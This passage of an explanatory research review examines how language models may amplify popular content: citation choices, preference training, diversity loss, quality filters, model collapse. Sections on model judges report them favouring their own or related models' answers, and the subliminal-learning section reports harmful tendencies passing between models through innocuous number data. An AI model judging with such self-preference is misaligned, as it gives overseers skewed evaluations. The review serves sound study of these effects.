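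Another possible explanation is that models often fail to name obscure papers correctly. More than half of GPT-4o's references matched no real paper, and if most of those were failed attempts to name little-known work, the remaining references would be mostly well-known papers. Algaba and colleagues tested this by comparing the real papers GPT-4o suggested for each article with the same number of the most cited papers in the article's own reference list. GPT-4o's papers still had a higher median citation count, so failures to name obscure papers cannot explain the whole preference for highly cited work. Among the ten newer models, the two that invented the most references also had the lowest median citation counts, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

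Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models and humans under more closely matched conditions. They removed single sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing, then gave six models the surrounding sentences and asked them to write a replacement with the same number of references. For the same kind of citation, the models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices. The difference was largest when the sentence cited work in support of a claim. It was much smaller when the sentence contrasted the paper with earlier work, and there two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did.

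The same experiment also measured a form of homophily, how often authors cite themselves or a direct co-author. Human authors did so in 7% to 10% of cases, while models citing on their behalf chose those same people in at most 1.6%. The models thus strengthened the advantage of well-known work and nearly removed the advantage of people close to the author. Karimi and colleagues combine these two tendencies in their network models, but the tendencies can move in opposite directions when a language model does the citing.

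These studies are good evidence that models favour leading papers more than human authors do, but they do not show that the papers gain *because* they are already widely cited. An author knows which dataset or technique a paper relied on, while a model given only an abstract or a few sentences has to predict it, and a famous general paper is the safer prediction. In that case, papers would gain from being general, even if they had few citations.

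### Swapping the majority

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) isolates the effect of group size by reversing whether male or female authors are the larger group and leaving everything else the same. The study took 660 papers from 22 fields, collected 50 of the works each one cites, and replaced the names of those works' authors with invented male or female ones. Four models then chose the ten most relevant works from lists of 20, 30 or 48. Every work appeared under both male and female names, so differences in quality cancelled out.

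In a study by He, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku gave men more than their proportional share when men had written most of the works on a list of at least 30. GPT-4o-mini mostly did not. When women had written most of the works, they received about their proportional share, sometimes slightly more. The study found no significant preference in lists split evenly between men and women.

An exponent above 1 would have helped a female majority as much as a male one. A constant advantage for men, with or without such an exponent, would have led the models to favour men in lists with equal numbers of men and women. The results show neither pattern, so they are only weak evidence that models favour a majority for being a majority, at least when they choose from a list in front of them.

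### Choosing papers without seeing who is famous

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, removed all signs of fame from the papers they showed to models. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics. The models saw the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and random years, but no journals or citation counts.

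Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received 120 separate requests, half for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Each request came with a random set of 30 papers, and the model could cite at most ten. The limit was needed because without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30, and the result looked like random choice.

For comparison, Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a model with no preferences, which picked the same number of papers at random from the same panels. The 12 most-cited papers (a tenth of the total) received 15.6% of the citations by chance. With real models, the top 12 received between 23.3% and 30.2%.

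| Model | Citations going to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The most striking result is that every model had at least two papers it never cited. Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, and a random choice would pick it about a third of the time, so the probability of missing a given paper all 30 times by chance is roughly 1 in 200,000.

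The models also tended to favour the same papers. For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often than chance it cited each paper. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for random noise. It was almost as high for models from different companies as for models from the same company. All eleven models chose the same paper in 2.5% of cases, which would practically never happen if they had chosen independently at the same overall rates.

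As a result, using several models helps little. The reading lists that a single model produced for different requests overlapped more than chance would predict. Mixing all eleven models equally removed 28% of this excess overlap. The best mixture Alemohammad and colleagues could find removed 45% of the average model's excess, mainly because it used only the three models with the weakest preferences. The best single model's excess was already 40% lower than the average model's.

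### What the experts chose

To test whether the models favoured the same papers because those were the most relevant, eight experts chose from the same panels under the same limit, completing 53 of the 120 requests. On those 53, the 12 papers the experts chose most often made up 18.9% of their selections, compared with 18.7% under random choice. The equivalent share for the models was between 24.5% and 31.9%. The models had written reviews while the experts had only selected papers, but a difference remained when the models were asked only for a list.

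One person completed 41 of the 53 requests, so the results are weak evidence of how experts vary. That should have made a stable preference easier to see, but none appeared. Whether an expert cited a paper in one half of the requests barely predicted whether one cited it in the other half (correlation 0.03, against 0.86 to 0.95 for the models). Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. But the comparison can't rule out that papers were selected without much care, which would produce the same near-random pattern.

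### What the models respond to

The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over papers on applications. For example, "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" did well, while a paper on 3D object detection did badly.

These preferences followed the content of the abstracts. GPT-5 mini favoured nearly the same papers as before when the titles and abstracts were paraphrased. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to a different invented author, year and place in the panels, the preference moved with the text. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and the invented surnames accounted for most of another 5%.

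It is still unclear why the models prefer this content. They may have learned from their training data which ideas researchers cite most. In that case they would be passing on an existing lead, even with the citation counts hidden. Or they may all favour the same features that make a paper look citable, which would give certain kinds of work a constant advantage. Alemohammad and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. The experiment shows that the models share a strong preference, but not that it favours papers that were already ahead.

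### Twelve rounds with model-written papers

The study then examined what happens when models' own papers join the literature. The 120 texts a model wrote in each round could be cited from the next round on. By the twelfth round, the catalogue held 1,440 papers, of which one in twelve was an original. Panels remained random. The study used eight models from OpenAI and Google, and left out the Claude models because they did not keep to the limit of ten citations over repeated rounds.

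The originals' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, which is still nearly twice their 8.3% share of the catalogue. (The figure for random choice in the first round is also 15.6%, by coincidence.) Meanwhile, the chance that a model cited an original when it appeared in a panel rose from 33% to 63% on average, and to 92% for one model. Under random choice, it would have stayed near 32%.

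Originals can receive fewer citations in total while each one available to the model becomes more likely to be cited, even if the model's preferences don't change. Suppose a model picks ten papers to cite from a panel of 30 and gives each original four times the weight of a model-written paper. Each original has a 33% chance of being cited if all 30 papers are originals, 48% if 15 are, and 65% if only two are, because more of the other papers have a lower weight. The total still falls, because two originals can receive at most two of the ten citations.

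Alemohammad and colleagues tested this by comparing the same original across panels from the same round. Its chance of being cited fell by up to 3.1 percentage points with each additional original in the panel. It fell for all eight models, though the drop was too small to be statistically significant for two of them.

Competition does not explain the whole rise. In the second round, when half the catalogue was model-written, the models cited human and model-written papers at almost the same rate. The constant fourfold weight in the example would have produced rates of 48% and 18%. The gap appeared later partly because models cited generated papers from later rounds less often. In the final round, they cited 40% of the first batch of generated papers they saw, but only about 28% of those from the fourth batch onwards. The study cannot separate a preference for human work from a difference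 in quality.

This is why Alemohammad and colleagues describe the preference as concentrated on fewer targets rather than amplified. Nobody retrained the models between rounds, and a citation did not make a paper more likely to appear in later panels. Citations influenced the catalogue only indirectly, because models wrote each new batch after reading panels from the previous one. The preference also did not grow. In the first round, the top tenth of papers received 9 to 15 percentage points more of the citations than they would have under random choice, and in the last round they received 2 to 11 points more.

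Models agreed much less about the model-written papers than about the originals, with a correlation between their preferences of 0.20 compared with 0.68. Each model still preferred some of the model-written papers, but these favourites mostly differed between models. This suggests that a shared preference for certain human sources does not necessarily carry over to the text models write.

### How preference training can favour common answers

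If models generally tilt towards common answers, training on human preferences is a likely cause, along with low sampling temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate answers have a "typicality bias", meaning that they tend to favour familiar text.

Preference training raises the expected rating of a model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability the pretrained model gives answer *y*, $r(y)$ the rating, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of this training is a model with probabilities

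$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose the rating has two parts, the answer's real quality $u(y)$ and a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha\,\log \pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the first formula multiplies $\pi_0(y)$ by itself raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. For two answers A and B, the result is

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{u(A)-u(B)}{\beta}$$

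This has the same form as the earlier equation for the odds. The exponent $\gamma$ is $1+\alpha/\beta$, and the constant advantage *c* comes from the difference in quality. If raters have no typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any such bias increases the share of the more common of the two. With $\alpha$ half as large as $\beta$, a 70/30 split between equally good answers becomes 78/22, and with $\alpha$ four times as large as $\beta$, about 99/1. A minority answer can still become the more common one if its advantage in quality is large enough.

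Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias, using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

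This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero, but the numbers don't translate directly into the percentages above, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Raters may also have had a good reason to like the more probable answer, since it could have been clearer even when both answers were equally correct.

As with low temperature, a bonus for typical text favours common wordings, which may not belong to the most common viewpoint.

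### Comparing answers with the training data

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each US state's name appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. When asked to name a state, models mostly gave a few large ones, such as California and Texas, far more often than those names appear in the corpus. When asked for several states with a probability for each, the models' average result was close to the corpus proportions. They had apparently learned those proportions and departed from them only when they had to give a single answer.

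This is probably the clearest demonstration of sharpening, because the corpus shares are known and models give the leading answers more often than those shares would predict. But the question is harmless, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for the private data companies use.

Models can strongly favour an answer that has only a tiny lead. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose at random among equally likely options, and they gave the same option in more than 94% of attempts. For some questions, the favourite was over a million times as probable as the alternative, so no temperature setting that companies allow would have balanced them. The paper traces this to post-training.

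A model can favour an answer that isn't the most common one on the web. Some models keep writing stories about a character called Elias, often with a lighthouse, though Elias is not the most common name in English fiction. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A small set of examples late in training can thus make a model favour an answer that wasn't already dominant.

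### Where variety disappears

Comparing a pretrained model with its later versions can show which stage of post-training narrows its answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from every stage. They generated 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

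The finished models kept little of the pretrained model's variety. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of that variety. "Think" was trained to reason step by step before answering, and "Instruct" to answer directly. "RL-Zero" was trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
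|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training is therefore only part of the cause. In the Think version, nearly all the loss of variety came earlier, when the model learned from example answers written by just two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but more during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss depends heavily on the training data and not just on the method. The loss was mostly in meaning, as the finished models expressed fewer ideas while using at least as many different words as before.

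Some of the reduction in variety was desirable. Removing wrong answers accounted for 62% of the reduction on one set of programming tasks, but about 17% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, an automated judge chose the finished models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become much more alike.

Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean a larger share for the majority, since a model that gave the rarest answer every time would have no variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Researchers need to know which answers gained share, as in the test with US states, before they can say that post-training favours the leaders.

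### Do different models give the same answers?

When text from different companies' models reaches the web, their errors add up if the models all exaggerate the same answer, but partly cancel out if each exaggerates a different one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that each had many possible good answers. They found that models repeated themselves and gave answers strikingly similar to those of other models.

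In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and also examined original answers from 43 models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in 3.3% of the original ones.

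This correction makes the concentration on a single answer look stronger. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the results for time exaggerate how similar models are in general. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who might also compare time to a river very often, since the idea is old. The results therefore can't show how much of the 80% or 90% the models added.

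The broader measurements had a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues compared how similar answers to the same request were with how similar answers to unrelated requests were. But any two answers about time resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them exceeded Jiang and colleagues' threshold for high similarity. The share was still two to three times as high among all pairs of answers to the same request, so some of the sameness is real.

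*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with human answers in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between answers to the same request was 0.857 for a single model and 0.657 for people. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike. The human answers came from about three different people, and a single person asked the same question several times might also repeat themselves. The comparison is still relevant to the web as a whole, because one model can now write text that many different people would otherwise have written.

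## Does anything in training favour text that resembles what is already there?

Homophily requires a choice that depends on similarity, whereas cumulative advantage requires only popularity. A model does not select text when it learns to predict its corpus, but other steps in training involve selection. Filters select web pages, developers select synthetic text by comparing it with real data, and models rate the answers of other models. Any of these steps could favour text that resembles what is already there, much as newcomers in the network model of Karimi and colleagues favour their own group.

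### How a quality filter scores a page

Many quality filters are classifiers, small programs that learn to tell two kinds of text apart. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. A developer collects a small reference set of text that counts as good and a random sample of ordinary web pages. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier learns from these numbers which set a document came from. It then scores every page in the crawl from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages.

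If the classifier is as accurate as possible and has seen equally many documents of each kind, the score of a page *x* is

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how common such pages are in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is how common they are on the web. A kind of page that makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web scores 0.95. A kind that makes up 10% of both scores only 0.5. Being common on the web therefore lowers a page's score, which is the opposite of cumulative advantage.

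Developers can also filter pages by popularity, but this seems to work badly. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), which compares ways of building a training corpus, tested keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank. A model trained on those pages averaged 26.1 points on a set of language tasks, compared with 27.5 without this filter and 30.2 with the best classifier.

Even filtering with a classifier does not turn a corpus into a larger copy of the classifier's reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered more and more strictly. The models' test results generally improved, but with most reference sets they eventually got worse at predicting the reference text. With two of the sets, they ended up worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. This happens because the formula can give a page a high score for being very unlike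 the ordinary web, so the filter removes bad pages more reliably than it finds pages typical of the reference set.

### Who and what the reference sets contain

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted as its examples of good text. Popularity thus entered through the reference set, even though the classifier did not count links. The filter also left some room for chance, keeping a page with score *s* with probability

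$$(2-s)^{-9}$$

That is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for zero.

In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim. A likely explanation is that people from similar backgrounds wrote much of the reference text, in which case the filter favoured writers who were socially similar to them. However, the study compared the schools' circumstances, not the opinions in the articles.

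Some later reference sets contain text that models wrote. DCLM's examples of good text came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that *Recycling the Web* by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) describes as synthetic. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the resulting set is mostly questions with answers and instructions, not encyclopedic or book-like prose. The DCLM team chose this mixture for its results. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.0 points with it, compared with 37.5 for a set similar to GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone.

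Other developers have done much the same. The filter in *MiniCPM4* (2025) was trained partly on textbook-style passages written by models, and one of the two classifiers in *GneissWeb* (2025) was trained on synthetic text and on pages that a model had rated as educational.

A model's ratings can shape a corpus even if the corpus contains none of the model's text. One example is FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the FineWeb corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and that these ratings were used to build a classifier fast enough for the whole corpus.

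### Do these filters favour model-written text?

A filter that learned from models' text or ratings might well favour pages that models wrote, and two experiments point in that direction. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. For 6% to 7% of the pages, FineWeb-Edu with a cut-off of 3 would reject the original but accept the rewrite.

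A model wrote every new version, so the experiment can't separate a preference for encyclopedic style from a preference for model-written text. A human editor following the same instructions might have raised the scores just as much.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to rate 100 pages by the criteria Llama had used for FineWeb-Edu. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. This suggests that the classifier learned to score somewhat too high from Llama's ratings, but these were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

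*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained small models to rewrite web pages, rewarding them for good ratings from an automated judge. It then scored the results with a different judge, DCLM's classifier. The cutoff for the top 10% was 0.018 among ordinary web pages and above 0.2 among the rewritten ones, so the two judges appear to favour some of the same qualities. For other rewriting methods, the cutoff was at most 0.03. Model-written text can therefore score far higher than web pages when the model is trained for quality, but otherwise the advantage seems modest.

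Rewriting can also help little-known sources. Almost two thirds of Yu and Xiong's high-scoring rewrites came from pages that had originally scored too low to enter the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues report about 82% for their method, although they used a new classifier that compared rewritten pages with each other. If a badly written page contains an unusual fact or opinion, that fact or opinion may enter the corpus only through a faithful rewrite.

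A third experiment found no general advantage for model-written text. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had 35 models write comments on YouTube videos and joined the comments into longer documents. They ran these and human comments from 2018 and 2019 through a typical filtering pipeline. Human comments survived best, along with comments from several models that were each given a theme or tone. Comments from a single model did worse.

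The pipeline removed documents with nearly the same meaning, which probably hurt the single model because its comments were repetitive. This deduplication is the reverse of homophily, since a document is less likely to survive if it resembles others. But comments are short and informal, and most filters are not designed to find such text, so the result may not apply to articles or guides.

These experiments used rewritten pages and artificial comments. A more direct test would take human-written and model-written pages on the same subjects from a recent crawl and compare how many of each pass the filter. DCLM's own results can't show this because, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) points out, its web pages date from before 2023 and probably contain little model-written text.

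The answer matters because filters determine how much human writing remains to anchor the corpus. If models wrote 10% of crawled pages and those pages passed the filter twice as often as the rest, they would make up 18% of the corpus. This advantage would be constant, like the earlier filter's preference for one style, and would favour model-written text on either side of a disputed question.

### Selecting synthetic text by comparison with a narrow reference

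Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it, to try to prevent model collapse. One way is to keep the outputs that most resemble real data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied cases where the real data cover only part of what the model should learn. For example, a hospital that cannot see other hospitals' records might compare synthetic records only with its own.

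In their mathematical model, the data are points from a normal distribution. Each generation has three steps:

1. A model fits a normal distribution to all the data so far and generates new points from it.
2. A filter keeps a fixed fraction of the new points, those closest to a target.
3. The selected points join the old data, and the process repeats.

Without the filter, the data keep nearly all their variance, about 98% on average if each generation adds 100 points. With the filter, Qiao and colleagues prove that the average moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though all the old data remain. After *t* generations, the total variance has an upper limit proportional to

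$$t^{-\psi}$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest fraction of spread that selection removes from a new batch.

The power law arises because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset. In generation *t*, the new batch is $1/(t+1)$ of the data, so selection multiplies the total variance by about $1-\psi/(t+1)$. Over many generations, the product of these factors shrinks like $t^{-\psi}$. In one dimension, with the target at the centre of the data, keeping the nearest quarter of the points gives a $\psi$ of about 0.97, so the variance roughly halves each time the number of generations doubles. Keeping the nearest 90% gives 0.38, and the variance falls by 23% per doubling.

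Qiao and colleagues proved this only for normal distributions, but they also simulated other distributions. The table shows how much of the original spread remained after 200 generations when each generation added 300 points and kept the old data.

| Starting data | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, wider in some directions | 96% | 7% |
| Several equal clusters | 102% | 7% |
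| Clusters of unequal size | 103% | 14% |
| Many extreme values (Laplace distribution) | 98% | 2% |

When new data replaced the old, selection reduced the spread to nearly zero in every case. Larger batches made little difference, because the selection rule, rather than sampling error, caused the loss of spread.

The team then trained image generators for ten rounds. They divided the reference photographs very unevenly among ten parties and used three standard methods to select new images that matched a party's own photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, two of the three methods produced worse images than random selection. On photographs of faces, all three did better than random selection, probably because even a biased set of faces shows what a face looks like. Selection also helped on CIFAR-10 when every party had a representative sample, so the danger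 comes from selecting with a narrow reference.

The only evidence on text is one small experiment. Qiao and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 7B on its own summaries of news articles, keeping those that shared the most wording with a reference set about technology. The resulting models did worse on other subjects than models trained on randomly selected summaries, and this gap appeared early and remained.

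As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues propose building a shared reference without exchanging the underlying records. Their method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. In one version, each party helps compute an intermediate dataset between its own records and the synthetic ones, and the method uses these datasets to calculate a separate set of scores for each party. During selection, each further match for the same party earns less credit. Under the logarithmic rule they suggest, a party's first perfect match adds 0.69 points and its second adds 0.41, so an example that suits a neglected party adds more to the score.

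The other version computes a kind of average of all the parties' data, which they can reuse when the synthetic data change. On CIFAR-10, the standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) was 71 with separate scores, 85 with the average and 106 with random selection. Qiao and colleagues report no test of the remedy on text, and they warn that a biased majority of parties could still distort the shared reference.

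The favoured kind of data need not be common. In the theorem, the data move towards the target wherever it lies, so a small minority close to the target would replace a large majority far from it. A web filter differs from this setting because people wrote most of the pages it selects, and new pages keep arriving. The theorem is more relevant to a developer who repeatedly generates text and filters it against the same narrow collection.

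### Models that judge their own kind

Models now rate other models' answers in tests and in post-training. A judge that favours its own answers, or those of related models, would come closest to homophily. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own answers about 10% more often than human raters did, and an early version of Claude preferred its own about 25% more often. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

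Newer measurements also vary widely. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that model judges gave their own answers with the ratings other judges gave the same answers. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing raw scores can make a difference in quality look like bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted rating of the same answers from the judge's rating. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 points and a rival's answers 6. If trusted raters give the judge's answers 7.5, the bias is 0.5 points, not the 2-point gap between the raw scores. This correction is only as good as the trusted ratings, and the trusted raters could share the judge's preferences.

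Self-preference might also be a preference for text that the judge finds easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with judges that checked answers against lists of specific criteria. It compared judges' own answers with equally predictable answers from other models, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability therefore can't explain all of the self-preference in programming, but hardly any remained in health. The comparison was unreliable for less predictable answers, because few of them were the judges' own.

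There is some evidence that judges also favour outputs from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested, which handle images as well as text, favoured their own outputs to some degree. In 9 of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs, though if each pairing had even odds, nine or more would show this preference about 7% of the time.

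Goel and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2025. They measured how similar two models were by how often they made the same mistakes, and found that model judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Tripto and colleagues found that models from the same company write more alike than models from different companies. A judge that rewards similar writing would therefore tend to favour models from its own company, even without identifying which model wrote the text.

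If developers use such ratings in post-training, the next model learns to write more like the judge. But these studies measured how much judges prefer certain models' answers. They did not test whether a judge rates an equally good answer higher because it agrees with the judge on a disputed question.

### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing sequences that broke a strict format, they trained another copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed between models this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,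 such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A small change $\Delta_T$ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. It follows that

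$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, and usually moves at least slightly in the same direction, whatever the examples are about. The argument assumes that both models have the same *J*, which is true when they start from the same weights.

Transmission through number sequences depends on how similar the models' weights are, so two models with different weights could transmit nothing this way even if they gave the same answers to every political question. If both are copies of one base model, one could acquire the other's habits even when their answers differ on everything. The effect is most relevant to a company that trains a new model on text from an older one with the same base. On the open web, text from many unrelated models and people would probably overwhelm it. Viewpoints stated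 openly in a text can pass between any two models through ordinary learning.

### Which of these steps are homophily?

In a network with homophily, each member favours its own kind, so different members favour different things. Models used as judges are similar, at least when they still favour their own answers after a correction for quality. If Claude overrates Claude's answers and Gemini overrates Gemini's, the result depends on which model is the judge.

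Quality filters partly work this way, because they favour text similar to a reference set, but they hold every page to the same standard, whoever wrote it. The parallel would be closer if developers kept adding text from their newest models to the reference set. Each new filter would then favour text like the output of models trained on data the previous filter selected.

Selecting synthetic data for its resemblance to local data also has only a partial effect. If ten hospitals each keep synthetic records that resemble their own, variety shrinks within each hospital but the differences between hospitals remain, much as groups in a network stay distinct when they have no links to each other. Subliminal learning resembles homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar others, but is not an example of it, because similarity between models affects what passes from one to another, not which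 models a developer connects.

A lead could reinforce itself if judges favour answers from their own model family. Suppose one family writes 80% of the candidate answers for a training set and another writes 20%. A developer draws two answers at random and keeps the one that a judge prefers. When the pair contains an equally good answer from each family, the judge picks its own family's answer 60% of the time. If the judges are also split 80/20, the larger family wins 56% of these mixed pairs, and its share of the selected answers rises to 81.9%. If answers and judges were both split 50/50, neither family would gain. But a family that supplied all the judges would gain even from a 20% share, because its advantage would come from judging rather than from its size.

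## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on model-written text?

Most of the evidence so far covers a single step, such as the one from a corpus to a model's answers, and even the twelve-round citation experiment involved no retraining. Other researchers have built the whole loop on a small scale, and nearly all of them follow the same procedure:

1. Train a model on human-written text.
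2. Have the model write a new batch of text.
3. Build the next training set from this batch, with or without older text and fresh human text.
4. Train the next model on that set.
5. Repeat, and compare the later models or their output with the human text and the first model.

When models are trained repeatedly on model-written text, rare content can disappear, majority content can take up a larger share, and the writing can get worse. Researchers have called each of these effects "model collapse", but one can happen without the others.

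### Replacing the old text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It concludes that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects in the resulting models, which lose the rare parts of the original data.

In their text experiment, first reported in 2023, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, first rose on human-written articles, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

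The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which is consistent with common content becoming more dominant. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, which looks more like an accumulation of errors. The experiment didn't track particular claims or viewpoints, so it can't show whether any majority view became more common.

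Shumailov and colleagues also studied a much simpler model, a normal distribution. Each generation draws *n* points from the previous distribution and fits a new one to them. They proved that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows forever. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the average wanders at random, not because rare values vanish. Rare values do also vanish, because the spread shrinks. With 100 points per generation, a typical run loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 generations. But the centre is as likely to move in one direction as the other, so this drift does not favour whatever was most common at the start.

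Variety also fell in later experiments that replaced all the human-written answers with model-written ones. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) trained six generations of OPT-350M to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Only the first generation learned from human-written answers, although the prompts always came from the human datasets. The output became less varied in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, especially in the more open-ended tasks.

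If these losses followed the rule that common things become more common, a feature's frequency should predict whether it increases or declines. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tested this with five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each over 11 generations without human text. In every generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts at a temperature of 0.9, choosing only among the 50 most likely tokens and avoiding the least likely of those. Liu then trained the model further on its own texts and counted 17 features of the language.

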